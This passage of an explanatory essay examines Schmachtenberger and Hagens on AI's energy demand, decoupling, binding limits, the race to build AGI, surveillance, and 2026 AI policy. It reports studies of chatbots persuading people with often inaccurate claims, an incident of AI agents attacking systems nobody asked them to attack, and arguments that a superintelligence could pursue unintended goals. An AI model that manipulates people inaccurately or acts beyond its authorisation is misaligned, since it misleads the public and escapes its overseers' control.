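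In a 2020 paper with the mathematician Matheus Grasselli and the economist Steve Keen, he found that λ stayed close to 5.9 gigawatts per trillion dollars (at 2010 prices) from 1980 to 2017, while energy use and accumulated output both more than doubled. On this account, past output built civilisation, which needs energy to keep going. An extra trillion dollars of output this year would permanently raise energy use by 5.9 gigawatts, or about 52 terawatt-hours a year. Energy use would keep rising even if annual output stopped growing, because each year's output adds to the accumulated total.

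If Garrett is right, an AI boom would leave the world with higher energy needs long after it ended. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) adapts his model to data centres, but energy researchers have disputed the theory since he first published it. The sum of past output includes centuries for which nobody has reliable statistics. Nothing is ever subtracted from it, so money spent on meals in 1900 counts as much as the same amount spent on a railway that still carries trains. The sum therefore can only grow, yet energy use sometimes falls, as it did in 2020. Two quantities that both rise smoothly can also keep a steady ratio for decades without one determining the other. The relation describes a few decades of world history well, but that is a weak basis for predicting what AI will do.

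### Can economies grow while emissions fall?

The main objection to the third circle is that many rich countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew. Economists call this absolute decoupling. In relative decoupling, emissions still rise, but more slowly than output.

Schmachtenberger replies that these countries moved their dirty production abroad and then congratulated themselves on their national figures. He calls this "statistical warfare". He thinks only global totals count, because no country makes everything it needs.

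Production has moved abroad. Brockway and colleagues found that the United Kingdom and Denmark reduced energy use while their economies grew, partly by relying on factories in other countries. Oman and colleagues show that France, the United Kingdom and Norway, which all have fairly clean electricity, import goods that cause large emissions abroad. They cite an estimate that internationally traded goods account for half of the emissions from making aluminium and about a third of those from making iron and steel.

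But researchers can correct for trade by counting the emissions from everything a country's residents consume, wherever it was made. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel did this in a 2023 study in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. Although Hickel is a leading critic of economic growth, they found that 11 rich countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019. Their consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions fell while their economies grew, so offshoring cannot explain the falls. The falls were very slow, however, and at the rates achieved, the 11 countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%.

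The world as a whole has not cut its carbon emissions while growing its economy. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual account by an international group of scientists, projected in November 2025 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement would reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes that year, up 1.1%. It also counted 35 countries whose emissions had fallen over the past decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing land, had grown by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.9% a year in the previous one.

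This contradicts Schmachtenberger's claim that all the effort on climate change has not even slowed fossil fuel use, if emissions are a fair guide. He made a related mistake about dams. He said that if fossil fuel use rises every year anyway, the world might have been better off without hydroelectric plants, which ruined rivers. But total fossil fuel use can rise even when clean power replaces some of it, and without the dams, power companies would probably have burned more coal.

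His claim that clean energy does not automatically replace older sources is better supported. Oman and colleagues point out that coal did not even end the use of wood for energy. In the early twentieth century, British mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels, about as much wood as the country had burned as fuel in the mid-eighteenth century. The researchers found only three materials whose total consumption has fallen: sheep's wool, asbestos and mercury. Governments banned or restricted the last two because they were poisonous.

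### Binding the gain

Schmachtenberger's remedy follows the same principle. Whenever someone builds a megawatt of renewable power, the law would require someone to shut down a megawatt of fossil power, and international agreements would prevent anyone from replacing the lost fossil power. He calls this binding and would also apply it to efficiency, so that a company could not use the resulting savings to expand.

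His rule would work better in megawatt-hours, which measure the energy delivered. Megawatts measure capacity, and a solar farm produces much less electricity over a year than a coal plant of the same capacity that runs most of the time. A one-for-one swap in megawatts would therefore cut the supply of electricity.

Hagens objected that even a fair swap could not sustain the world's current energy use of about 19 terawatts, so people would have to agree to use less and want different things. Schmachtenberger welcomed the point and said that their discussion had moved from technology to law and economics and then to culture, and that a solution needs all three.

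Clean sources would have to supply less than the 19 terawatts, because much of that energy escapes as waste heat from engines and power stations. An electric car, for example, needs far less energy per mile than a petrol car. Hagens's objection is stronger for aviation, shipping, steel, cement and fertiliser, where Oman and colleagues see no clean substitute that could take over at scale in the near term. A binding rule covering those industries today would force them to produce less.

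Schmachtenberger used chemical pollution to show why companies will not restrain themselves. PFAS, or "forever chemicals", are in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam, and the Civilization Research Institute says researchers have found them in every sample of rainwater they have tested. He said Dow had been sued for $10.3 billion over them, but the company was 3M, which agreed in 2023 to pay American water suppliers at least that much. He said removing just the PFAS released each year would cost $16 trillion, while the industry earns $30 billion to $40 billion.

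The first figure probably comes from ChemSec, a Swedish environmental group, which in 2023 put the yearly cost of PFAS to society at €16 trillion, including health care and clean-up. It is a rough estimate, and nobody would filter the chemicals out of every river when they could stop making most of them. Even if it is 100 times too high, the unpaid cost is still several times the industry's revenue. PFAS is an extreme case because the chemicals last so long and cost so much to remove. By comparison, a carbon charge of $20 a tonne added about $9 to a $70 barrel of oil in the earlier example.

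Governments already use a form of binding when they cap emissions. Companies need a permit for every tonne they emit, and the government limits the number of permits, so total emissions cannot exceed the cap even if one company becomes more efficient and expands. In *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, Berner, Bruns and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their work on rebound in Europe and the United States. They argue that efficiency alone may be of limited help, so governments should tackle carbon emissions directly.

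The European Union has run the best-known cap since 2005. It covers power stations, heavy industry and flights within Europe. Emissions from these sectors have roughly halved, though renewable subsidies and weak industrial output also contributed. To stop companies from avoiding the cap by moving abroad, the EU began charging importers in 2026 for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods. This directly addresses Schmachtenberger's complaint about offshoring, but only for some products and one market. By contrast, the AI industry's own efforts are voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative*, 37 AI companies joined a coalition that promises to develop standards for reporting energy use and to share research on efficiency, neither of which limits total energy use.

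A cap also has to stay in force, and Schmachtenberger warned that industries that lose money from a law hire more lobbyists to try to reverse it. A carbon cap also limits only carbon, so a mine that runs on solar power could stay within it while clearing a forest. Binding limits, in his sense, would also have to cover land, water and toxic waste.

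## Concentrated power, public knowledge and the race to build AGI

Binding limits need a public that can demand them and governments that can keep them in force. Schmachtenberger fears that AI will weaken both, because it gives more power to the few companies and states that control it and helps whoever has the most money win public arguments. He also thinks the people building AI have convinced themselves that nobody can stop.

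### The case for racing

In the 2024 episode of The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger described an argument that he says everyone who decides to run an AI company ends up making. According to this argument, AGI is inevitable because developers only have to scale up existing systems and nobody can stop all of them, especially those in China. Whoever builds it first and can control it will run everything forever. If nobody can control it, it may kill everyone, but then it hardly matters who built it, and the builder might have the best chance of merging with it. Either way it is better to be first, so any harm along the way is worth it.

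The argument treats the chance of disaster as fixed. But racing raises that chance, because developers in a hurry spend less time on safety. Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, have a 10% chance of disaster if they work carefully and 50% if they hurry, and that one who hurries alone always finishes first (the numbers are invented):

| | A wins | B wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 45% | 45% | 10% |
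| Only A hurries | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Only B hurries | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Both hurry | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If B is careful, hurrying raises A's chance of winning by only five percentage points, and A gives up a 45% chance of living in a world run by B. If A values disaster at zero, hurrying makes sense only if A thinks life under B would be worth less than a ninth as much as winning. If B is hurrying, A should hurry too. So the race depends on how much the developers fear each other and whether each trusts the other to be careful.

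Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found something similar in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, teams that don't mind losing to each other take no risks, and the danger grows as teams become more hostile to each other.

Schmachtenberger says the case for racing to build AGI is motivated reasoning. Each founder concludes that he should win instead of deciding that someone else is better qualified and going to help them. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared its speed, and Ilya Sutskever had just left OpenAI to start another company. The criticism is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose 2018 charter promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, though OpenAI has continued to compete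 with Anthropic and Google.

Some of his evidence is imprecise. He said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had remarked several times that AI would probably kill everyone but create some profitable companies first. Altman said something similar in 2015, before OpenAI existed, but he spoke of the end of the world and seemed to be half joking.

Schmachtenberger also called transhumanism "pretty universal" among people who want to speed up AI. He meant the belief that people should upload their minds, or that machines should replace biological life. He offered no evidence, and a few minutes later he allowed that people have different motives. Two of his examples count against his claim. Elon Musk compared humanity to a boot loader, the small program that starts a computer, but in 2014 he wrote that he hoped we were not one. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Schmachtenberger credits with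 the ideal of becoming purely computational beings, doubts that digital computers can be conscious. The case for racing doesn't depend on transhumanism, because fear of a rival is enough reason to race.

Schmachtenberger also denies that anyone can win the race to build AGI. Nobody wins a nuclear war, and he thinks a world that one party dominates through AGI would be a dystopia at best. He is right if nobody can control AGI, but if one party can, that party wins and everyone else lives under its unchecked power. This gives the rest of the world a good reason to oppose the race, but it won't deter a competitor who wants that power.

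In the 2023 episode of The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger explained why cautious developers rarely set the pace. Companies that play down the risks reach the market first and earn money they can spend on lobbying. Those that study the risks properly either spend their money on safety or decide not to build, and then have little influence.

### Reading everything

Hagens asked whether the industry could easily brush people aside even if 95% of them understood the dangers. Schmachtenberger replied, "Not yet. But very soon", and gave surveillance as the reason. States have long been able to collect people's messages, but before AI nobody could read them all, so a rebellion could still form in secret.

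Suppose the people of a country send 2 billion messages a day. An official who reads one every five seconds gets through 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so the state would need about 350,000 officials to read them all. If the messages average 15 words, a cheap language model that costs 15 cents per million words could process them for $4,500 a day.

Schmachtenberger's examples go beyond what the technology can currently do. He said AI can see everything in a room from the way Wi-Fi signals bounce around it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reconstructed people's poses this way in *DensePose From WiFi* (2022), but their system performed much worse in rooms with an unfamiliar layout. He also expects live satellite video of the whole planet soon. Planet Labs, the company he named, photographs nearly all the world's land every day, but each pixel is about three metres across, too coarse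 to show a person.

Better evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of protests. Officials bought more after unrest, and the purchases reduced later protests. The suppliers also then developed more new software, including for commercial customers. AI can therefore help a repressive government stay in power. The study does not test whether AI could turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

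### Money and persuasion

Schmachtenberger thinks arguments spread because someone pays to promote them and hires researchers and authors to support them, not because they are good. He compares environmentalists who criticise AI to peace activists opposing the arms industry. A documentary may briefly change people's minds, but they soon forget it.

AI's backers spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. But they had not won over the public. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

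Hagens asked about a newer danger, that AI's owners might use personalised propaganda against environmentalists. Schmachtenberger replied with his warning about industry lobbyists and didn't discuss personalised propaganda.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have since measured how well chatbots persuade. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with a control group. They also checked 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims.

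Conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Personalisation, which Hagens had worried about, added less than half a point to the effect on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while the best prompt, an instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence, increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26 points, but nearly 30% of its checkable claims were inaccurate.

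These results support the fear about public knowledge more than the fear about targeting. A chatbot can change people's minds without knowing much about them by giving them many claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This doesn't require a rich company, because the right training made a small open model about as persuasive as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The main limit is attention, since a political campaign would have to get people to talk to the chatbot, whereas the researchers paid them to do so.

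Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

### Proving safety first

Because some harms are permanent, Schmachtenberger wants to reverse the burden of proof. If an action might cause an irreversible catastrophe, its backers should have to show first that it is safe. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weaker form, which says only that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage.

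His example is leaded petrol, which he says lowered Americans' IQs by a total of a billion points before the law stopped it. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated 824 million in a 2022 study, fairly close to his figure. The history supports his point even more strongly than his account does. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 and suspended sales in 1925, after workers who made the additive had died. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban. For decades afterwards, the industry's chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, insisted that critics had to prove harm first, and regulators began to phase out the lead only in the 1970s.

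Governments already apply Schmachtenberger's rule to medicines. Since 1938, American manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. But patients can die while they wait for a drug, and delaying AI could lead to deaths in the same way. Schmachtenberger admitted in 2023 that if his daughter were dying of cancer, he would not want to hear about slowing AI down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

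By a rough calculation, delaying AI by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. About 60 million people die each year, and the calculation assumes AI could prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then lose 30 million lives, or 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people alive. The threshold is lower if the medical benefits are smaller or if future generations count. But a delay that doesn't improve safety would only lose lives, and there is no agreed way to weigh a cancer cure against permanent surveillance.

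Hagens asked who would enforce the principle, since AI leaders could claim that nuclear war and ecological collapse make it riskier to stop. Schmachtenberger answered that whoever leads the race should offer its rivals an agreement.

### Catastrophe or dystopia

A body strong enough to enforce an agreement on everyone could also become a tyranny, a dilemma Schmachtenberger described in 2023. If competing groups stay independent, they remain in a multipolar trap, in which each does things that harm everyone because any group that holds back alone loses. That leads to catastrophe. But if one group becomes strong enough to restrain the rest, nobody can restrain it, which leads to dystopia.

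He thinks AI makes central control more practical. Planned economies failed partly because planners could not keep track of every product and resource, and in 2024 he suggested that sensors and AI could. One reason for doubt is the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices draw on knowledge no planner can collect. For example, a sensor that counts the loaves on a shelf can't measure how much customers would give up for one.

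Schmachtenberger wants a "third attractor", a way of coordinating the world that prevents catastrophes and still has checks and balances. It would use computers much as democracy used the printing press. He describes what the system should achieve, but says little about what its institutions would be, who would create them or how they would survive competition from armies and companies. He called putting it into practice "a real tricky thing" and left it for another conversation.

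AI might at least help people reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had an AI write statements for groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But they were ordinary citizens, who had no military power or market share to lose by agreeing.

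The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because rivals have sometimes restrained themselves without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This was easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available. AGI has no obvious substitute, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips.

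### Could the leaders stop?

Schmachtenberger argues that competitors with no chance of winning have to race for whatever security they can get, while the leader is strong enough to propose a halt. In his view, leaders who say they have no choice are hiding a wish to win. He expects both sides to cheat and spy at first, but thinks they could build real trust if they tried. He says arms races now receive a lot of money, while efforts to stop them receive almost none.

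History only partly supports him, because a leader's offer is not enough if the other side can't verify it. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. Both countries signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check, and they destroyed nearly 2,700.

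In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They do not think those tools exist yet, so a binding agreement may be harder than Schmachtenberger suggests.

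In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever its rivals did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his call. So did Altman and Musk, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026).

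*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this in November with an outline for legislation. The outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier AI in general. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

So leaders can propose restraint, as Schmachtenberger said. But Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which keeps much of the case for racing. He also argues that Anthropic can do more to raise the industry's safety standards when it is ahead. Schmachtenberger would recognise this as a founder arguing for his own company, though Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

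The results so far are modest. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In October, safety advocates objected that a leaked bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

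Agreement between countries has gone no further. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Nothing yet prevents the two leading countries from racing, though a few months is a short time to negotiate a treaty.

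### Hagens on institutions, growth and extinction

None of Amodei's five headings mentions energy, materials or economic growth. Hagens had made a similar complaint in February 2026 about Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which compared powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. In *A Country of Geniuses*, Hagens (2026) praised Amodei for being open about the dangers of his own product, but found almost nothing in the essay about energy, water or ecological limits.

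Most AI safety research tries to make models do what people intend. Hagens calls institutions "the real alignment layer", because he thinks most harm comes from bad incentives and from organisations that leave others to deal with the damage they cause. An AI that does what people intend will still help a company pollute if the law allows it. He wants to know who deploys these systems, under what liability rules and audits, and what happens to them when they fail. He also wants treaty-level coordination between countries.

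His deeper objection is that hardly anyone asks what AI is for. The future Amodei hopes for includes economic growth of 10 to 20% a year, which would double the economy every four to seven years. If energy use kept its past relation to output, 10% growth would raise energy use by 5 to 7% a year, doubling it in 10 to 14 years. To keep energy use level, the world would have to cut the energy it needs per dollar of output by about 9% a year, but it has cut it by only roughly 1% a year since 1971. Hagens doubts that such growth is physically possible, and fears that the geniuses would only make the world reach its physical limits sooner.

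He also suggested that governments may be unable to slow down, because they are counting on AI to help them outgrow their debts. He called this speculation. If he is right, even an AI company that wants limits will struggle to get them.

By then Hagens had also widened his view of the danger. In a December 2025 episode of The Great Simplification, he interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued that developers grow AI systems by adjusting about a trillion numbers without understanding the result, so a superintelligence would probably pursue goals nobody intended and transform the Earth in ways humans could not survive.

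Hagens listed other worries about AI, including lost jobs, military uses and electricity demand, but said extinction was "a different class" of problem. In his introduction he called it "arguably the widest boundary risk" that AI creates. This follows from his definition, since extinction would affect everyone alive and all later generations, and transforming the Earth would probably kill most other species too. But extinction fits poorly with the three circles, which describe AI that does what its users want, and limits on carbon, land use or pollution would do little to prevent it.
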